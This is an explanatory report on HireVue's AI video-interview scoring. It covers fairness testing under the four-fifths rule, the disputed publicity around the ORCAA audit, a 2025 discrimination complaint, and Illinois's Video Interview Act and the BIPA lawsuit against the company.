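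HireVue added a test of statistical significance to the four-fifths rule, to check whether a gap is too large to be due to chance. It would not release an assessment that failed both tests. If the evidence was partial or inconclusive, it would advise the employer not to use the assessment to disqualify people, though the employer could ignore this advice. Using both tests is stricter than using the four-fifths rule alone. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the five-point gap in ORCAA's example would be statistically significant at the 5 percent level HireVue used, so it would seem to count as partial evidence even though its ratio of 0.93 passes the four-fifths rule.

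The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with averages 0.2 standard deviations apart, the largest gap HireVue's researchers later reported in employers' samples. If 70 percent of the higher-scoring group pass, about 63 percent of the other group do, and the ratio is 0.90. With the same scores, if only the top 10 percent of the higher-scoring group pass, about 7 percent of the other group do, and the ratio drops to 0.69, which fails.

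Checking one characteristic at a time can also hide a gap. Suppose there are equal numbers of black women, white women, black men and white men. Black women and white men pass at 60 percent, and the other two groups at 80 percent. Men and women then both pass at 70 percent, as do black and white candidates, so both ratios are 1. Yet black women pass at three-quarters the rate of white women. ORCAA describes the ratio as a comparison within a single protected class and does not mention combinations of classes.

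More basically, the rule does not test whether the scores are a valid measure of candidates. An employer who chose by coin toss would easily pass, given enough candidates. In TechTarget's article, Engler called the rule a "bare-minimum check". Jacob Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, said employers can optimise to it and "be just that racist but not more racist".

### The dispute over HireVue's publicity

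HireVue's press release called the audited assessment "a representative use case". ORCAA, which had encouraged the company to pick a challenging case, had written that it was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". ORCAA also said the audit was not comprehensive and excluded custom assessments, which predict outcomes at a single employer, such as sales or performance reviews. The models HireVue's executives described to the Post in 2019 were of this custom kind.

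HireVue also slightly changed the key quotation in its release. ORCAA wrote "The assessments work as advertised" in a report about pre-built assessments for early-career hiring. HireVue printed this as "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised", which reads as if it applied to all of the company's assessments. The next sentence of the release names the early-career use case but describes it as representative.

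Engler accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit and of preferring "favorable press" to "legitimate introspection". He objected that the audit had not examined the products that drew the criticism. He could not quote the report, because HireVue required anyone who downloaded it to agree not to share it. HireVue had quoted one favourable line in its own press release, but Zuloaga defended the terms to TechTarget, saying the report might contain proprietary methods and that HireVue did not want people to quote it "haphazardly".

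HireVue told The Markup that it had made the report public and that the release had specified the scenario. Zuloaga added that the request to focus on a single use case came from ORCAA, and that the one they chose had "substantial overlap with the assessments most HireVue candidates go through". Parker also denied any mischaracterisation.

HireVue has a point about the audit's scope. Engler wrote that ORCAA had proposed more holistic examinations, but the eight-page report contains no such proposal, and Appel defended the narrow focus as a way to explore one context exhaustively. HireVue's defence of the word "representative" is weak, because although the audited assessment may well overlap with others, the auditor had declined to vouch for that in writing.

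O'Neil declined to comment to Engler and told The Markup that she could not comment on the HireVue audit. Appel, speaking to VentureBeat, linked complaints about the release of the results to the lack of legal standards for audits. Liz O'Sullivan, whose company Arthur sells tools for monitoring AI bias, said that by turning ORCAA's "very thoughtful analysis" into marketing, HireVue was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field".

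HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) still repeats the quotation, brackets included. It describes ORCAA's work as "a detailed analysis of our AI technology and algorithms" and doesn't mention the limits on the audit's scope.

### What HireVue scores now

HireVue continued to score interviews with algorithms after dropping facial analysis. In January 2021 Parker told Kahn that about 20 percent of customers used algorithmic scoring and that it was becoming more popular. Zuloaga told SHRM that pauses and tonality in speech were still small factors and that HireVue was reviewing them for bias. Parker later told TechTarget that HireVue would also drop vocal tone because it no longer had predictive value. As with facial analysis, HireVue would leave it out of new models and remove it from old ones when they were reviewed.

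By the time of the 2025 statement, only the transcript counted towards an interview score. Another company, Rev.ai, provides the system that produces the transcript. HireVue has built models to score it on 19 competencies, and these are still trained on human ratings. A typical assessment takes 15 to 25 minutes and has four to six interview questions and two or three games that measure mental ability or personality.

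Transcription errors therefore matter more than they did when the words were one of several inputs. HireVue reports that Rev.ai gets fewer than 10 percent of words wrong on average for English in the United States, and between 7 and 10 percent for white, black, Hispanic and Asian applicants. It also says Rev.ai did better than its competitors on non-native speakers, but gives no error rate for them. Many of these errors would not change the meaning of an answer.

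Some of the changes address objections EPIC raised in 2019. Candidates can now refuse AI scoring, in which case a recruiter rates the same recorded answers, and HireVue says that refusing does not exclude anyone from the hiring process. Candidates can also receive a feedback report, which HireVue recommends but the employer can switch off. Candidates who want to challenge a decision must go to the employer, which also decides on requests for disability accommodations.

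### The 2025 complaint against Intuit and HireVue

That division of responsibility is at issue in a complaint filed on 19 March 2025. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), its Colorado branch, the legal group Public Justice and the law firm Eisenberg & Baum submitted it to the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. They accuse HireVue and the software company Intuit of violating Colorado's anti-discrimination law, the Americans with Disabilities Act and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits job discrimination based on race.

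The complainant, D.K., is a deaf Indigenous woman who had worked for Intuit for more than five tax seasons. According to Public Justice's *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, she had earned positive feedback and annual bonuses, and applied for promotion to seasonal manager. The job required a HireVue video interview. She says Intuit refused her request for captions made by a person because HireVue's software had subtitles. According to New England Biz Law Update (2025), the complaint alleges that no subtitles were available when the interview began, while Public Justice says many of the questions lacked them. In both accounts, she had trouble following the questions and used Google Chrome's automatic captions, which can be incomplete or wrong.

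Intuit did not promote her. She then received feedback that she believes was generated by software. It advised her to give "more concise and direct answers" and to "practice active listening". In an account published by the ACLU of Oklahoma, she called the comment about listening "deeply offensive" to a deaf woman.

The complaint makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that Intuit denied her a reasonable accommodation. If the questions lacked usable captions, that would be a barrier even if a person had rated every answer. The second, as HR Dive reports it, is that HireVue's platform performs worse when it evaluates deaf and non-white speakers. To prove this, the complainants would need to show that an algorithm scored this interview, since HireVue also sells video interviews without AI scoring, and that it scored such speakers less accurately. HireVue's 2025 statement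 gives error rates for ethnic groups, which partly answers the claim about race, but none for deaf speakers. The filing is a request for the two agencies to investigate, not a finding against either company.

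## What did Illinois law require, and what happened when candidates sued?

Illinois's law on AI scoring of video interviews, the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, was signed on 9 August 2019, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2019). That was three months before EPIC complained to the FTC, and the Act took effect on 1 January 2020. It gives candidates no right to sue, so those who sued HireVue relied on an older state law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008.

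### How the Video Interview Act came about

Jaime Andrade, a Democratic state representative from Chicago, heard about AI hiring in a graduate data class at DePaul University. "People should have a right to know this is happening," he said in TechTarget's *A backlash emerges over automated interviewing*. He worried that the technology would count against people from cultures where smiling or direct eye contact is less common, but he did not want to ban it.

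Mary Flowers, another Chicago Democrat, was the bill's harshest critic in the Illinois House. She thought it was too permissive. She called the practice "racist artificial intelligence" and argued that a law built on consent would give employers "a way out". Andrade answered that employers were already using the software. The House passed the bill by a wide margin.

Illinois lawmakers weakened the *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act* before passing it. As Andrade introduced it, the bill required employers to erase every video within 30 days of completing the hiring process. The Senate changed this to deletion on request at the urging of the Illinois Chamber of Commerce. The chamber's lobbyist, Tyler Diers, told TechTarget that automatic deletion would stop employers from using the interviews to improve the software, and that candidates might want to reuse a video. Andrade's draft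 also required notice and consent to be in writing, but the final Act does not.

Another change made the law broader. The draft required notice only that AI might analyse "facial expressions", while the Act covers analysis of the whole video interview. Under the original wording, the notice requirement would have become largely irrelevant to HireVue once it stopped scoring faces.

HireVue supported the bill. Parker (2019), in *The Artificial Intelligence Video Interviewing Act*, called it "business as usual" and told customers to expect "very little, if any, change", because HireVue's products already required candidates' consent. If he was right, the Act did little to change the practices EPIC challenged that November.

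### What employers must do

The Act applies to employers that use AI to analyse video interviews recorded by applicants for jobs based in Illinois. According to the Illinois Compiled Statutes (2023), before asking for a video, the employer must tell applicants that AI may analyse the interview to consider their fitness for the job, explain how the AI works and what "general types of characteristics" it uses, and obtain their consent.

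The employer may share the video only with people whose expertise or technology is necessary to evaluate the applicant. If the applicant asks, the employer must delete the video within 30 days and instruct anyone else with a copy to do the same, including any backups. A vendor such as HireVue must follow that instruction, but the Act's other duties apply to the employer.

The explanation can be thin. In 2019 an employer could arguably have met the requirement by writing that the software compared a candidate's words, voice and facial movements with those of successful employees. The candidate would not have learned that facial movements could make up 29 percent of the score. The deletion rule covers videos but does not mention scores or models that a company has already trained on the videos.

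The Act does not define artificial intelligence, so an employer with fairly simple scoring software could argue that the law does not apply. The Act also sets no penalty and names no agency to enforce it. Andrade told TechTarget that he expected later legislation, perhaps including a right to sue over discrimination.

The Act also does not protect applicants who refuse AI evaluation. An employer may not use AI to evaluate them, but it does not have to evaluate them another way, so it could apparently reject them. Ifeoma Ajunwa, then a professor of labour relations and law at Cornell, supported the consent requirement but warned that consent means less when the employer has power over the applicant. HireVue's current policy lets candidates choose a human rater, which the Act does not require.

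### Does a glance from a recruiter count?

Andrade returned to the subject in 2021 with an amendment meant to reveal racial bias. The amendment, *Public Act 102-0047*, has been in force since January 2022 and applies to an employer that "relies solely" on AI analysis of a video interview to decide who gets an in-person interview. The employer must report the race and ethnicity of the applicants it invites, those it turns away and those it hires. The state's Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity must then report each year on whether the data "discloses a racial bias".

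Suppose 1,000 people record interviews and the software ranks them. A recruiter glances at the top 60 names, removes ten after watching their recordings, and invites the other 50. The employer could say it did not rely solely on AI, because a person changed the outcome. But nobody watched the other 940 recordings, and the ranking alone eliminated those applicants.

The Act does not define "solely", but it refers to determining whether "an applicant" will be selected. This suggests looking at each applicant's case separately, in which case the employer would have to report. The argument for reporting is even stronger if the recruiter only glances at the list and invites the top 50 unchanged. Even then, an employer that would rather not report could plausibly answer that the recruiter was free to change the list.

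The wording leaves employers other ways to avoid the requirement. Many HireVue assessments combine interview answers with games, so a ranking based on both does not rely solely on a video interview. An employer whose next stage is a live video call could also argue that it is not choosing people for an "in-person" interview.

The data could be useful if employers filed it. If half of the 1,000 applicants were black and half were white, and the employer invited 20 black and 30 white applicants, the invitation rates would be 4 and 6 percent. Their ratio would be 0.67, which is below the four-fifths threshold. The state could see this gap but not its cause. It could not see a similar gap for women, older applicants or disabled people, because the amendment covers only race and ethnicity.

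No employer filed anything for at least the first three reporting years. Kristin Richards, director of the Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity, told lawmakers this in letters in June 2023 and June 2024. The department's *2024 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report* (July 2025) also reported no filings for the year ending November 2024. The department issued its *2026 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report* in June 2026, but the report's entry in the state library's catalogue does not give the number of filings.

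Without data, the department could not conclude anything about racial bias in those three years. Perhaps no employer in Illinois relied solely on AI, or perhaps some did but did not know they had to file, or ignored the requirement because the Act sets no penalty. The 2025 report is a single paragraph of findings and mentions no attempt to identify employers that should have filed. Some employers may well have come close to relying solely on AI. In the hiring process that ORCAA described in its 2020 audit, the lowest-ranked candidates were rejected without human review, although games also counted toward that ranking.

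A newer law is broader. Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in hiring and other employment decisions, and has required employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions (Austin and Litchfield, *Illinois Takes Aim at Artificial Intelligence in Employment*). The Illinois Department of Human Rights announced proposed rules on that notice in May 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence in Employment*, 2026).

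### The suit over face scans

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) regulates the collection of biometric identifiers, which the law firm Paul Hastings lists as retina or iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. Before collecting one, a private company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data. People can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one.

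Kristen Deyerler, a Cook County resident, sued HireVue in the Circuit Court of Cook County on 27 January 2022. She wrote in her *Class Action Complaint* (2022) that she had applied for a job with Varsity Tutors around September 2019 and interviewed through HireVue. She alleged that HireVue had extracted her facial geometry to score her, without written consent or a public retention policy. She sued on behalf of everyone in Illinois whose biometric data HireVue's interview software had collected, which she estimated to be thousands of people. The case was in federal court by March, according to Law360's docket for *Deyerler v. HireVue Inc* (2022), and five more candidates joined her in an amended complaint.

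Deyerler's complaint cited the Washington Post's 29 percent figure as evidence that HireVue collected facial geometry, but that figure described the AI assessments, which most of HireVue's customers did not buy. HireVue based its factual defence mainly on this distinction. Bloomberg Law's *HireVue Attempts to Escape Biometrics Suit Over AI Interviews* (2022) reports the company's argument that nine of the ten interviews at issue had collected no visual data. Richard Simmons, a former HireVue executive, declared that only one of the six plaintiffs, Max Ellithorpe, had interviewed with the assessment add-on.

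If HireVue could prove this, it would matter a great deal to the other five plaintiffs and could greatly reduce the damages. In a hypothetical class of 2,000 people with one violation each, damages would be between $2 million and $10 million. If only one in ten of them had gone through an interview that measured their face, the range would fall to between $200,000 and $1 million.

### What the judge decided in 2024

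HireVue asked the court to dismiss the case. When ruling on such a motion, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. Judge Jeremy Daniel of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois let most of the case continue in his order of 26 February 2024, *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc*.

HireVue first argued that an Illinois court had no power over a Utah company with no meaningful presence in the state. Daniel could consider the company's declarations on this question, and in them HireVue admitted that it had a service agreement with an operating division of Health Care Service Corporation, a Chicago-based insurer that had interviewed Ellithorpe. HireVue cited cases in which courts lacked jurisdiction over vendors whose customers used their technology in Illinois, but those vendors had not known about the use. Daniel held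 that HireVue had knowingly sold to the Illinois market. The other five plaintiffs could stay in the case because they alleged that they had also interviewed for Illinois jobs while in the state.

BIPA does not apply outside Illinois, so the relevant events must have happened "primarily and substantially" in the state. HireVue said that any biometric data was stored elsewhere, while the plaintiffs alleged that they had sat in front of their webcams in Illinois. Judge Daniel put off deciding whether the law applied until the two sides had produced evidence.

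Daniel also had to consider whether HireVue had collected biometric identifiers at all. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the company argued that its scans were not biometric identifiers because it did not use them to identify anyone. HireVue had relied on much the same distinction between recognition and analysis in public. It helped less here because BIPA lists face geometry by name, and Daniel found that an allegation of collecting face geometry was enough for the claim to proceed. But the plaintiffs had alleged that HireVue used the scans to "identify and assess" candidates, so the order leaves some room to argue about whether BIPA covers a scan that identifies nobody. It also leaves open whether software that measures a smile or a lowered brow takes a scan of face geometry, a technical question that evidence might have settled.

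HireVue also argued that the Video Interview Act barred the suit. When two laws conflict, courts generally apply the more specific one, and the Act specifically covers AI analysis of job interviews. If HireVue had won on this point, a law that Andrade wrote to inform candidates would have taken away their right to sue.

Daniel rejected the argument because the two laws can apply at the same time. Their rules on consent, retention and disclosure differ, but a company can follow both, and nothing in the Video Interview Act suggested that lawmakers meant to repeal any part of BIPA or limit the right to sue under it. The order does not mention a simpler reason to reject the argument, which is that Deyerler gave her interview in about September 2019, before the Act was in force.

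HireVue also argued that its contracts with health insurers brought it under BIPA's exemption for certain financial institutions. Daniel called the claim "apparently novel" and said it was too early to decide.

HireVue did win on the claim that it had unlawfully profited from biometric data. The plaintiffs argued that customers paid for the software that collected the data, but Daniel held that selling software is not the same as selling or profiting from the data itself, and that the plaintiffs had not explained how this had harmed them. He let the claims about consent, the missing retention policy and disclosure to data-storage vendors go ahead. The ruling did not establish that HireVue had scanned anybody's face unlawfully. On the disclosure claim, for instance, Daniel wrote that he had to accept the allegation "whether or not" it was true.

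### How the case ended

The plaintiffs later filed a second amended complaint, and in about November 2025 Daniel refused to dismiss that one too. On 20 January 2026, both sides filed a joint stipulation ending the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026). By then three plaintiffs remained.

No settlement is publicly known. A joint dismissal soon after a defendant loses a motion often suggests a private settlement, but the plaintiffs may just as well have decided that they could not prove their case, especially if HireVue's records showed that its software had not measured faces in most of the interviews.

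It is also unclear whether the plaintiffs can sue again. Under the federal rules, which the court in *D'Angelo v. Penney OpCo, LLC* restates, this kind of dismissal is "without prejudice", meaning the plaintiffs may bring the same claims again, unless the parties agree otherwise, as they usually do when they settle. The stipulation should not end other candidates' claims, because the class was only proposed, but time limits may have run out for many interviews from 2019 and 2020.

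Lawmakers had meanwhile made BIPA less costly for defendants. Capitol News Illinois reports that, in an early ruling, a federal judge applied the change to a former trucking-company employee's pending suit, cutting the possible damages from at least $75,000 to about $15,000. The change matters more for workers who scan a finger at every shift than for a candidate who sat one or two interviews.

### What each law gives a candidate

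| | Video Interview Act | BIPA |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | AI analysis of recorded interviews for jobs based in Illinois | Collection of biometric identifiers, such as face geometry |
| Binds | Employers; vendors only when told to delete a video | Private companies, including vendors |
| Before the interview | Notice, an explanation of the AI, and consent | Written notice of purpose and duration, and a written release |
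| Deletion | Within 30 days of a request | On a schedule the company must publish |
| Remedy | None in the Act | A suit for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation |

BIPA is much stronger than the Video Interview Act for a candidate whose face the software has measured, because it lets the candidate sue the vendor directly. But BIPA does not require a company to explain how it turns a scan into a score, while the Video Interview Act requires a general explanation. Neither law entitles candidates to see their scores or requires the scores to predict job performance.

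The laws also cover different places. Someone in Chicago who records an interview for a job in Indiana may have a BIPA claim, but the Video Interview Act does not apply because the job is outside Illinois. The Video Interview Act does apply to someone in Indiana who seeks a job in Chicago, but BIPA may not.

Both laws protected HireVue's candidates for only a short time. The Video Interview Act took effect in January 2020, and HireVue began leaving facial analysis out of new models that March. A candidate scored today probably has no BIPA claim over the score, because scoring a transcript requires neither a scan of face geometry nor a voiceprint. The Video Interview Act should still apply, since the transcript comes from a recorded interview, but the candidate cannot sue under it.
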